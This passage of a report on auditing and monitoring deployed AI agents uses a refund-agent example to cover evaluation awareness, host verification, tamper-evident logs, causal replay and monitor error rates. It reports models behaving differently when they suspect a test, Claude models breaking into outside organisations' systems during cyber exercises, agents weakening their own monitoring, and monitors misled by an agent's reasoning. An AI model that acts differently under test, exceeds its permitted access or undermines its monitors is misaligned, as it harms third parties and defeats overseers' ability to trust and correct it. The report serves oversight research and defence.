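ASD's ACSC and its partners warned that agents may behave differently during evaluation. There is now good evidence that models can tell when they are being evaluated. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

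That experiment measures what models can do when asked, but some models also bring up being tested unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, guessed that it was being evaluated and named the benchmark. Its successor, Opus 4.7, mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In its June 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of such awareness significant and adds that the model does not always put it into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 puts this awareness into words significantly more than earlier models did.

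Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that offered it a temptation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on openly available models, in which such edits had small effects at most. The effect probably depends on the model and the temptation, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction for it.

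Developers and evaluators already treat the problem as serious enough to withhold results. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who refused to issue an assessment for the same reason.

Li and colleagues point out that the error could go in either direction. A model may behave well in response to signs that it is being watched, or badly in response to signs that it is in a simulation, where nothing can be harmed. More runs don't help, because 3,000 clean tests would still put an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions. The refund auditor is better placed than most, because real customers' messages and an exact copy of the shop's tools give fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario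 about blackmail. That should reduce the problem but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

### Is the audited model the one that customers get?

A company that hosts a model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This can change the model's behaviour. Hosts also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that when Moonshot AI compared companies hosting its open model Kimi K2, some hosts' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference version's. At Anthropic, a bug that kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks.

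The obvious check is to rerun a request and compare the answers, but batch effects can make an honest host's answer differ. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) to tolerate those small differences and still catch larger ones. It works as follows:

1. **Agree on the details.** The host and the verifier fix the model, its numerical precision, the temperature, the sampling method and a random seed.
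2. **Generate.** At each position, the host's software uses the seed to produce a random number for every possible token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. With the right kind of random numbers (Gumbel noise), this gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula.
3. **Recompute.** The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. The seed lets the verifier recreate the same random numbers and work out which token the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
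4. **Score the divergence.** If the two tokens match, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the total of the verifier's token and the total of the host's token, up to a fixed maximum.
5. **Decide.** The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set by running honest installations.

At temperature 1, the refund agent's three tokens have scores of 2 for "refund", 1 for "ask" and 0 for "refuse". If the seed produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, adding these to the scores gives totals of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3, so the trusted copy picks "refund". A host that returned "ask" would get a divergence score of 0.2, and one that returned "refuse" would get 1.8. Rounding can change the choice only when the top totals are nearly tied, so an honest host's divergence scores stay close to zero.

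In tests on three open models, over 98% of an honest host's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens of output, with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered installations. Compressing the model's stored intermediate results to 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The basic method could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for the largest model when the honest installations used a mixture of chips.

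The shop's main obstacle is that the verifier needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Vendors of closed models don't release them, so only the vendor, or someone it trusts with a copy, can run the check. The host must also let the verifier set the seed, except at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Anyone can already spot-check a host of an open model at that setting, but a dishonest host could serve the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

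A successful check is evidence only that the declared model produced a batch of text from the stated inputs. The text may still be wrong, and since the audit the shop may have changed the agent's instructions, memory or tools, which are all inputs to the model.

### One certificate or repeated audits

A one-time certificate applies to one version of the agent, on one date, with one set of cases. Any of these can change, so it makes sense to repeat the audit, perhaps with a hundred cases a day, separately from any monitoring of the agent's live decisions. But repeating the audit makes a false alarm more likely. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

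In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) evaluated the common industry practice of rerunning a standard statistical test on the most recent results each time a new one arrives. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. An engineer who trusted it would often roll back a healthy service. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

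Sequential tests solve this by allowing continual checking from the start. They can be thought of as a bet against the agent. Suppose the auditor is testing the hypothesis that the agent still fails at most 0.1% of the time, but worries that the rate has risen to 0.5%. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and, after each run, multiplies the money by the probability of that result at a 0.5% failure rate, divided by its probability at 0.1%. A wrong decision multiplies the money by 5, and a right one by about 0.996.

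If the true rate is 0.1%, this is a fair game, because 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 is almost exactly 1. If the rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the £1 ever growing to £20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often the auditor looks or when they stop. So the auditor can raise the alarm at £20 and keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% over the whole audit, instead of 5% a day. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. This version goes back to a test Abraham Wald published in 1945.

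The protection makes detection somewhat slower. If the failure rate is 0.5% from the start, the money reaches £20 after about 900 runs on average, or nine days at a hundred cases a day. In those nine days the live agent would make about 450 wrong decisions. Detection takes longer if the agent performs well for months before it deteriorates, because by then the auditor has lost most of the £1. Zhou and colleagues therefore also build versions that test for a change partway through.

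A change in the grader may also set off an alarm. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled and has the grading model score them again at regular intervals. Because the examples are fixed, the grader must have changed if its scores drift away from the human labels. In all 60 trials in which Li replaced the grading model with another version, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause.

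Sequential guarantees still depend on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied sequential change detectors to real streams of forecasts, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends testing such an alarm before deployment on data in which nothing is wrong, and publishing how often it goes off. Kaplan uses a similar check, comparing two sets of answers from one unchanged model to confirm that the measured difference is close to zero. The shop can do the same before launch, while it still has a version of the agent that it knows has not changed.

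## Can an incident be reconstructed and its cause found?

An operator can reconstruct what an agent did if the run was recorded in enough detail. Finding the cause is harder. The operator has to rerun the model from different points in the failed run and compare how often it fails from each, so the answer is usually a probability.

Suppose the refund agent paid £900 on a forged receipt three weeks ago, and the shop has only just noticed. The receipt is still in the shop's inbox, but the returns policy, the agent's memory and perhaps the model have since changed. Anything the shop didn't save at the time is probably gone.

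### What a trace has to contain

| Item in the trace | What the shop can do with it later |
|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model, including instructions, memory and retrieved documents | See what information the model had, and put a model back in the same position |
| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Check whether the same model is still available |
| Random seed, where the server offers one | Regenerate the same answer on a deterministic server |
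| Versions of the tools and of the agent's own program | Distinguish a software change from a change in the model's behaviour |
| Each proposed tool call, the call that actually ran, and its result | Locate the error, and list the actions that need correcting |
| Identities of the customer, the agent and any other agent that gave it work | Establish on whose authority the agent acted |
| Rule checks and approvals, with the text the approver saw | Find out whether a safeguard failed or never existed |

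Recording the proposed call, the executed call and the result separately helps locate a fault. If a shop's model proposed a refund of £90 and the payment system received a request for £900, the fault lies in the software between them. If the model proposed £900, the shop has to examine the model's decision.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes this separation in its design for recording agents. Each entry has eight fields: the proposed action, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the versions of its code, and the agent that delegated the task. A proposal at the IETF, which develops internet standards, draws a related distinction between whether an action was permitted and what the agent actually did. An authorisation record made beforehand shows only whether the action was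 permitted.

Existing records often have gaps. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored four sets of records on whether they had the fields needed to reconstruct a decision. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 out of 1, although the records looked equally informative. None of them contained enough to rerun a decision under changed conditions. Four sets are too few to describe the industry, but Solozobov also cites earlier work which found that logs often omit retries, approvals and handovers between agents, which an investigator needs to find out why, for example, a refund went out twice.

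### Detecting changes to the log

An employee who wants to hide a wrong refund might edit the trace afterwards, and so might an agent with access to its own log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The recorder runs each entry through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then stores that code in the next entry. Here are three entries with invented, shortened codes:

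| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 5120 | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Refund £900 | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | Email the customer | b71c | 52de |

Each hash covers its entry's content and the previous hash. If someone changes £900 to £9, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 08e4, but entry 3 still contains b71c, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. The forger could also change entry 3 to match, which would change its hash from 52de. No later entry would expose this, so the forgery would work unless somebody had kept a copy of 52de elsewhere.

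Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this weakness by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. Their full design also seals the log in batches of 100 entries. It hashes the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one code represents the whole batch (a structure called a Merkle tree). Comparing the log with the sealed batches exposed changes to the last entry as well.

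A dishonest operator could still keep two complete, internally consistent versions of the log and show them to different people. To prevent this, the recorder publishes a code for each batch on a public blockchain, so that only one version can match. At the fees the team assumed, publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about 92 cents a day for the refund agent's 40,000 daily tool calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

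Recording takes little time or storage. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, which for the shop would be about two seconds of processing and 20 megabytes a day. Most of the test data was synthetic, and the real agent traces used to check the speed contained only 38 events.

An intact chain is evidence that nobody changed the entries after the recorder wrote them, but the log may still be incomplete. If the refund agent has a second route to the payment provider that bypasses the recorder, a refund made that way will be missing and the chain will still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The shop can partly make up for missing entries by comparing the log with the payment provider's statement. Entries can also be false, because an attacker who takes over the machine can write new ones with valid hashes.

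The chain can also preserve a model's written reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy problems, and the vendor's contract may forbid customers to store it. I think that is a real loss for investigators, though they would need to check written reasoning against other evidence before relying on it.

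### Volume, privacy and access

A log made for rerunning decisions has to include everything the model read, so it can be much larger than one made for settling disputes. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder containing the full model calls, tool calls, software environment and replay rules. If the refund agent calls its model five times per request and sends 40 kilobytes of text each time, the shop has to store about 2 gigabytes a day, a hundred times as much as the 20 megabytes above. It can reduce this by storing repeated text, such as the agent's instructions, only once.

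Recording a random sample of runs would save more space, but it is a poor choice for an agent that moves money. If the agent made ten wrong decisions a day and the shop kept 1% of its traces, it would have the trace of about one wrong decision every ten days.

Large logs are also hard to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right entry. They wrote the queries themselves and compared their design with plain text logging, so a mature commercial system might have done better than the text search.

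Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that NovaFabric adds a fixed 4.56 seconds to a fully recorded run, plus roughly half a millisecond per call. The fixed overhead is negligible for an agent that works for hours, but it would add up to nearly 13 hours of processing a day if the shop started a new program for each of its 10,000 daily requests.

If the recorder fails, NovaFabric lets the agent continue by default and notes the gap in the run's folder. That default is sensible for an agent that summarises documents, but a shop whose agent issues refunds may prefer to stop payments until the recorder works again.

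Complete traces contain customers' messages, addresses and sometimes passwords. NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses by default, although its design principles call for this to be optional. Its scanner removes access keys in known formats, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili says the scanner can miss passwords, several kinds of login token and personal data in general, among other things. A separate masking tool covers some of these.

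Encryption limits who can read the traces. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys. Deleting one customer's entry is harder because the system derives the individual keys from a key for the whole batch. If the operator can derive the entry's key again, destroying it doesn't make the entry permanently unreadable. The operator has to destroy or replace the key material for the batch.

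The agent should also not be able to alter its own record. In NovaFabric, the agent's program can write to the folder that holds its trace, so the recorder treats the folder as untrusted once the run ends. If it finds links or special files there, it deletes them and marks the run as tampered with. Earlier versions lacked this check, so the agent's program could plant a link that made the scanner that looks for secrets overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine.

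A safer arrangement is to send every tool call through a separate program that records it and immediately copies the record to write-once storage on another machine. If only that program has the password for the payment provider, the agent can't issue a refund without leaving a record.

### Reading back a run or generating it anew

Engineers use the word "replay" both for reading a recorded run back and for asking the model to decide again. Reading a run back reproduces the original outputs because it retrieves them from the record. It can show whether the agent saw a receipt and who approved a refund, but not how the agent would have behaved if the receipt had been different.

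NovaFabric offers several modes of replay. Its forensic mode lets an investigator inspect a run without executing anything. Its mocked mode runs the agent's program again but supplies the recorded model answers instead of new ones, which is useful for testing a repair to the surrounding software. If the shop adds a rule that blocks refunds over £500 without approval, an engineer can check that the rule stops the recorded £900 request. The test does not show whether the model would make the same request again.

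Mocked replay can also do damage if some tools are still live, because rerunning the agent's program might issue the £900 again. NovaFabric refuses to run any tool that could change something unless the operator explicitly permits it. It also stops with an error if the program makes a model call that has no recorded answer.

An engineer has to generate new output to learn how the model behaves. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that with a hosted model, "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." Even on a deterministic server, the engineer would have to try many seeds to estimate how likely the mistake was.

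### Which step caused the failure?

The step that needs fixing is often different from the one that does the damage. In the forged-receipt case, the refund call moved the money, but the agent had effectively decided to pay when it accepted the receipt as genuine.

Asking another model to read the trace and name the faulty step has worked badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best judge identified the right step only about 14% of the time. Solozobov cites another 2025 test, in which the best model scored 11% at finding errors in traces. Current models may well do better, but a judge reading a transcript still sees only what happened in one run.

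Shah's method, published in June 2026, makes the agent decide again. It works as follows:

1. **Restore.** The engineer puts the agent back in the exact state *s*ₖ it was in before step *k*, with all earlier steps as they happened.
2. **Resample.** The same model draws a new action *a*ₖ from that state. Nothing else changes.
3. **Run forward.** The agent continues to the end, making new decisions at every later step. The engineer repeats this many times.
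4. **Compare.** The engineer calculates the share of reruns that end badly, with a confidence interval, and compares it with the original failure.
5. **Find the point of commitment.** After testing every step, the engineer picks the last one at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference.

Suppose the shop reruns the £900 case a hundred times from each step and gets these results:

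| Step resampled | Wrong refunds in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30 |
| 2. Judge the receipt | 30 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100 |
| 4. Email the customer | 100 |

The point of commitment is step 2, where the agent judges the receipt. This is the last point at which a new decision can still prevent the refund. Once the agent has accepted the receipt, every rerun ends in a refund. Looking up the order in step 1 appears to matter as much only because an agent restarted there also has to judge the receipt again.

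With a hundred reruns, the 95% interval around the 30% is about 22% to 40%, so the agent would probably accept this forgery again fairly often. If only one rerun in a hundred had gone wrong, the shop might reasonably have treated the case as a rare error and looked for weaknesses elsewhere first.

The last-step rule can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the agent pays wrongly only if it misreads the order date and also accepts the forged receipt, and each mistake has a 30% chance of recurring on a rerun. Resampling the first step reruns both steps, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%. Resampling only the second step lowers it to 30%. The rule would identify only the second step as the cause, even though the failure needed both mistakes. Nor can the two reductions be treated as separate shares of the cause, because 91 and 70 points add up to 161, and there are only 91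 points to explain.

Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who contributed to a joint result. It averages how much a step adds to the failure rate when the engineer keeps the step as it originally happened:

- If the other step is free to vary, keeping the misread date raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, or 21 points.
- If the accepted forgery is also kept, keeping the misread date raises the rate from 30% to 100%, or 70 points.

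The average is 45.5 points. The second step gets the same share by symmetry, and together they account for all 91 points. In a simulated case with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence. The estimates summed to 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

The engineer can also use the program to force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context or switch to another model. If wrong refunds fall from 30% to 2% when the engineer removes one sentence from the agent's memory, that sentence is a likely cause.

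The evidence for this method is still limited. Shah validated it on small simulated processes with a known cause, and the demonstrations used mocked tools that always behave the same way. A real investigation needs simulated payment and order systems that can give plausible responses even to calls the original agent never made. It also needs the original model, which the vendor may have changed or withdrawn. Reruns can also be expensive. At a hundred reruns per step, testing four steps takes 400 runs, but testing all the steps of an agent that took 1,500 actions would take 150,000, so an investigator has to choose which steps to test.

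### Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests

Anthropic used a similar approach on real incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were taking part in security exercises that required them to attack a fictional target. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

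Saved transcripts made the discovery possible. After OpenAI reported a similar problem, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within two days, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

In a second report in September, Anthropic wrote that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is evidence against further failures like the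 known ones, but much weaker evidence against failures that leave different signs.

**Anthropic changed its first explanation within six weeks.** In July, it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they found were simulated, and the company largely accepted this. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude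 had written.

The revision is based largely on reruns. For the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the company first showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified them as real in about 1% of its actions.

The investigators then returned to the point just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the whole explanation, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. The belief still had some effect, because the model always abandoned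 its original route when the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, however, it looked for a simulated alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. In the unmodified reruns, it engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A developer who had attributed all the incidents to confusion about simulations would have chosen the wrong fix for this model.

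The reruns also cast doubt on a hopeful finding. In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack on its own after recognising that the target was real. When the company reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in other runs, but the fact that it stopped in the original transcript may have been luck.

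Anthropic's reruns have some of the same weaknesses as Shah's method. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the tool results, and a model that starts halfway through a harmful run may partly be continuing the behavior already in it. To see what models would do from the beginning, the company built a new simulated scenario that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and ran it 150 times for each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

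With 150 runs per model, the difference between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be chance. The results don't distinguish the two newer models from each other. The percentages are less informative about real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because, whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates.

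Written reasoning misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the reasoning led it to classify the actions as having no real stakes. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Even so, the investigators trusted the models' reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. It therefore makes sense to keep the reasoning where the vendor allows it, and to examine the actions separately.

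Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the models' training, but it found one likely contributor. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. At the time, the two versions behaved similarly in safety tests, and employees found the released one more usable. In a later experiment, adding a broader set of such exercises reduced biased reasoning. The company now considers leaving out the original exercises a mistake.

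Outsiders can check only part of this account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access to the other transcripts and to employees for an independent investigation. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a letter before the September report objecting to the company's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He wrote that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs.

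## Can continuous oversight detect and stop failures in time?

Continuous oversight means checking a service for as long as it runs, with the ability to interrupt it. It can prevent a harmful action only if a check happens before the action. A check made after the first wrong refund has gone out may still stop the next hundred. The shop can have an employee approve refunds beforehand, run automated monitors while the agent works, read a sample of finished runs, and take reports from outsiders.

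Operators have little established practice to copy. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed the field for NIST, which published the work in March as NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in spring 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories:

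| Category | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether its output is clear and good |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and rules |
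| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects are good for people |

If a shop monitors only whether its servers respond, it covers operations but not functionality, and would miss every wrong refund. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants told them it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do when someone finds an anomaly. The report records practitioners' opinions, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

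### Approval before the action

If employees spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests, the shop would need 83 hours of review a day, or about ten full-time employees, and would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Most operators who want human approval will therefore reserve it for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as refunds over £500.

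Approval works only if the reviewer evaluates the request. LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026), an article for engineering managers, warns that reviewers who approve more than about 95% of requests are confirming them rather than evaluating them. The article gives no measurements to support this threshold, and it would mislead the shop if an employee reviewed every refund. With ten wrong decisions in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and one who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%, so the approval rate would be almost useless for telling them apart. The threshold makes more sense for a small group of suspicious requests, where a 97% approval rate would be a bad sign if a fifth of the requests should be rejected.

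LeadDev's other recommendation, to measure the reviewer's catch rate, is much more useful. The shop could mix 50 forged receipts in with the real ones over a month and set the payment system to discard the forgeries. If the reviewer stopped 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The forgeries have to resemble real receipts, and the reviewer must not know which receipts are tests. The shop should also repeat the test, since a reviewer who was careful in the first week may approve out of habit by the tenth.

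The catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer sees. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "receipt checked, kettle broken, refund £900", the reviewer cannot tell that the receipt is forged. To check the agent's work, the reviewer needs the receipt itself and the order record.

### Automated monitors during a run

Ordinary monitoring software watches for crashes, slow responses and error codes. As LeadDev points out, a language model that gives a wrong answer still returns a success code. The shop therefore needs monitors that examine what the agent does. Simple programs can check amounts, but judging whether a customer's story is plausible usually takes another language model.

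A monitor can stop a payment only if the system holds the payment until the monitor has checked it. Anthropic built such a monitor for its internal tests after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Letting the agent continue during the check avoids the delay, but a £900 refund may be complete before the alert appears.

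Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful runs and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The shop gets about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. In general, if a share *b* of runs is harmful, the monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

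*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Because nearly all runs are harmless, cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would improve the quality of the alerts far more than catching every harmful run, which would barely help.

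The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor judges whole runs or individual tool calls. If it judges each of the four tool calls in a run separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it will flag about 3.9% of harmless runs, or nearly 400 a day.

At five minutes per alert, 109 alerts take about nine hours, slightly more than one employee's workday. That employee sees eleven false alarms for every real one and may start dismissing alerts quickly. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real ones, the monitor and the employee stop only 7.2 of the 10 harmful runs. Letting the monitor block runs without human review avoids this loss but wrongly turns away about 100 honest customers a day.

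The total number of alerts is also a poor guide to whether the agent is getting worse. If harmful runs doubled to 20 a day, the monitor would raise about nine more alerts, but nobody would notice because the daily total varies by about ten in either direction by chance. The shop should instead track the number of alerts that employees confirm as real, which would rise from 9 to 18.

### Using AI to monitor AI

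The main argument for AI monitors is scale. The refund agent makes 40,000 tool calls a day, and no affordable team of people could read them all. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. AI monitors can also judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a photograph shows the damage the customer describes. Anthropic relies heavily on AI monitors. It describes the classifiers that enforce its usage policy as Claude models with special prompts or extra training, and it can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm.

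The main objection to AI monitors is that they may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. The harmful runs are the ones in which the agent has already made a mistake. A forged receipt that fooled the agent is more likely than an average forgery to fool a monitor built on the same model. A monitor that catches 90% of the mistakes in a general test could therefore do much worse on the mistakes this agent makes.

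A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches harmful runs the first one misses. Suppose a service produces ten harmful runs a day and two monitors each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, so about one harmful run gets through every ten days. If they always miss the same runs, about one gets through every day, and the second monitor adds only false alarms.

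The monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. This is some evidence for the objection, because the monitor had relied on the agent's mistaken account of the situation. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in those incidents, and a model that did would be a harder test for the monitor.

This kind of oversight appears to be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study, based partly on 25 expert interviews, of how current oversight methods could degrade. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

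AI monitors are still worth using, since for most of the 40,000 calls the realistic alternative is no check at all. But they should get different evidence from what the agent had. One monitor could see only the agent's actions and the original documents, without the agent's explanation. A simple program, which persuasive text cannot influence, could compare the payment provider's statement with the shop's orders. The agent should not have permission to change the monitor's settings or switch it off.

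### Sampling finished runs

Reading a random sample of finished runs can reveal failures that the monitors were not designed to catch, but it is slow to find rare ones. If employees check 100 runs a day and one in a thousand is wrong, they have about a 10% chance of seeing an error each day. They would need 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the agent completes 10,000 runs a day, it would have made about 300 wrong decisions by then.

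Random samples are especially poor at catching errors that affect a small group. LeadDev describes a typical fault as affecting 3% of requests, concentrated in one group of customers, and moving the overall quality score by less than its normal variation. In the shop, that group might be the 300 people a day who write in Portuguese. If the agent decides 5% of their cases wrongly, it makes 15 such errors a day. A random sample of 100 runs a day contains about three Portuguese cases, so it takes around 20 days to have a 95% chance of catching one of the errors. If employees instead read 20 Portuguese cases a day, they have the same chance after about three days. LeadDev recommends reporting results for each group separately.

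Employees also need a way to know the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found that correct labels for live cases are often expensive, arrive late or never arrive. The shop may learn that a receipt was forged only weeks later, when the manufacturer says it never made a kettle with that serial number.

Reviews of finished runs can find weaknesses before they do harm. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. But Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which went undetected for about seven months.

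### Reports from outsiders

Sometimes the people affected by a failure notice it before the company running the AI does. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* cites a Reuters report about an OpenAI agent that spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

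Outsiders can report only what they notice and have a reason to mention. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who wrongly receives £40 probably won't. Complaints would therefore make the agent look too strict even if most of its errors were overpayments. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops had a similar worry about automatic surveys, which most people ignore and mainly unhappy users answer.

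An outsider also needs to know whom to tell. Anthropic publishes a disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, which is useful to a researcher who already knows that Claude is involved. But an organisation that finds a strange entry in its web records may not know which company's agent made it, or even that an agent made it.

### How long detection has taken

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone who can respond. It excludes the time the operator then takes to tell the people affected. Two incidents from summer 2026 had almost the same total delay, but for different reasons.

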